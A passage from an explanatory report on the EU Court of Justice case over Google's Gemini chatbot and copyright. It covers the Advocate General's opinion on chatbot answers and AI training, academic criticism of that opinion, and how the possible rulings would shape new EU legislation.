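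He proposed a two-part test for the chatbot's answers. The first part is whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall. The second is whether its answer only reports the facts, or reuses the article's wording and presentation so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

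In the swimming pool example, the newspaper would have no claim if the chatbot said only that the council could not afford a new boiler. It might have one if the chatbot retold the reporter's account of the council meeting in recognisable form. This would disappoint many publishers, because they lose the reader's visit even when the chatbot gives only the short answer.

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may* (2026) called the opinion a setback for Google. This is fair regarding the chatbot, but the opinion's position on training was about as favourable as the company could have hoped for.

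In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition law scholar Schrepel (2026) criticises the opinion's economics. He counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with Google, and he writes that no competition authority has found this. If he is right, a favourable judgment would give publishers a right that most of them could not risk using against Google, because it supplies their readers.

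The judges are now deliberating. They often rule three to six months after an opinion, which would mean between February and May 2027. Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (2025) also expected no ruling before 2027. A February judgment would give the Commission time to adapt its draft, but with a May judgment it would probably have to delay its proposal or rush it.

### How the ruling would change the task of a new law

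The Court can answer the questions about training and about chatbots independently, so one result from each half of this table could apply.

| If the Court rules that ... | Position under existing law | What a new law would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 covers training | Developers may train without payment unless the rights holder has opted out | Create a right to payment, if legislators want one, and make opt-outs work |
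| Article 4 does not cover training | Developers need permission to train in the EU | Make mass licensing possible, or add a new exception with payment |
| The training questions are inadmissible | The dispute continues in national courts | Decide whether Article 4 covers training |
| Article 15 covers recognisable answers | News publishers can act against some answers, but not against bare facts | Help publishers detect such answers and negotiate a price |
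| Article 15 does not cover chatbot answers | Publishers must rely mainly on ordinary copyright | Extend the press publishers' right, if legislators want to protect news from chatbots |

If Article 4 covers training, creators could no longer argue that developers have been breaking the law, at least for works without an opt-out. If it does not, AI companies would need new legislation more than authors do, because they could face claims for damages over past training in the EU. They might then accept a statutory payment in return for legal certainty.

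The German output payment could work under either ruling, because it does not depend on whether the training was lawful. But AI companies would see it very differently, because under the first ruling they would pay to use works that Article 4 already lets them use for free, while under the second they would be paying for a permission they lacked.

If the Court declines to answer the training questions, it could answer them later in Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION, provided that Germany's Federal Court of Justice refers the case to it. Szpunar gave his opinion in Like Company nineteen months after the referral, so an answer in Kneschke's case would probably come after June 2027.

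The EU could change the rules whatever the Court decides. The Court is interpreting the 2019 directive, which the Parliament and the Council can amend as long as they respect the EU's international obligations and its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Szpunar's opinion already supports Germany on one point, Hubig's argument for charging for output instead of training. He considers that Article 15 can govern Gemini's answers without breaching the principle of territoriality. But he was writing about answers that reuse a press publication, and the payment Hubig proposes would cover much more.
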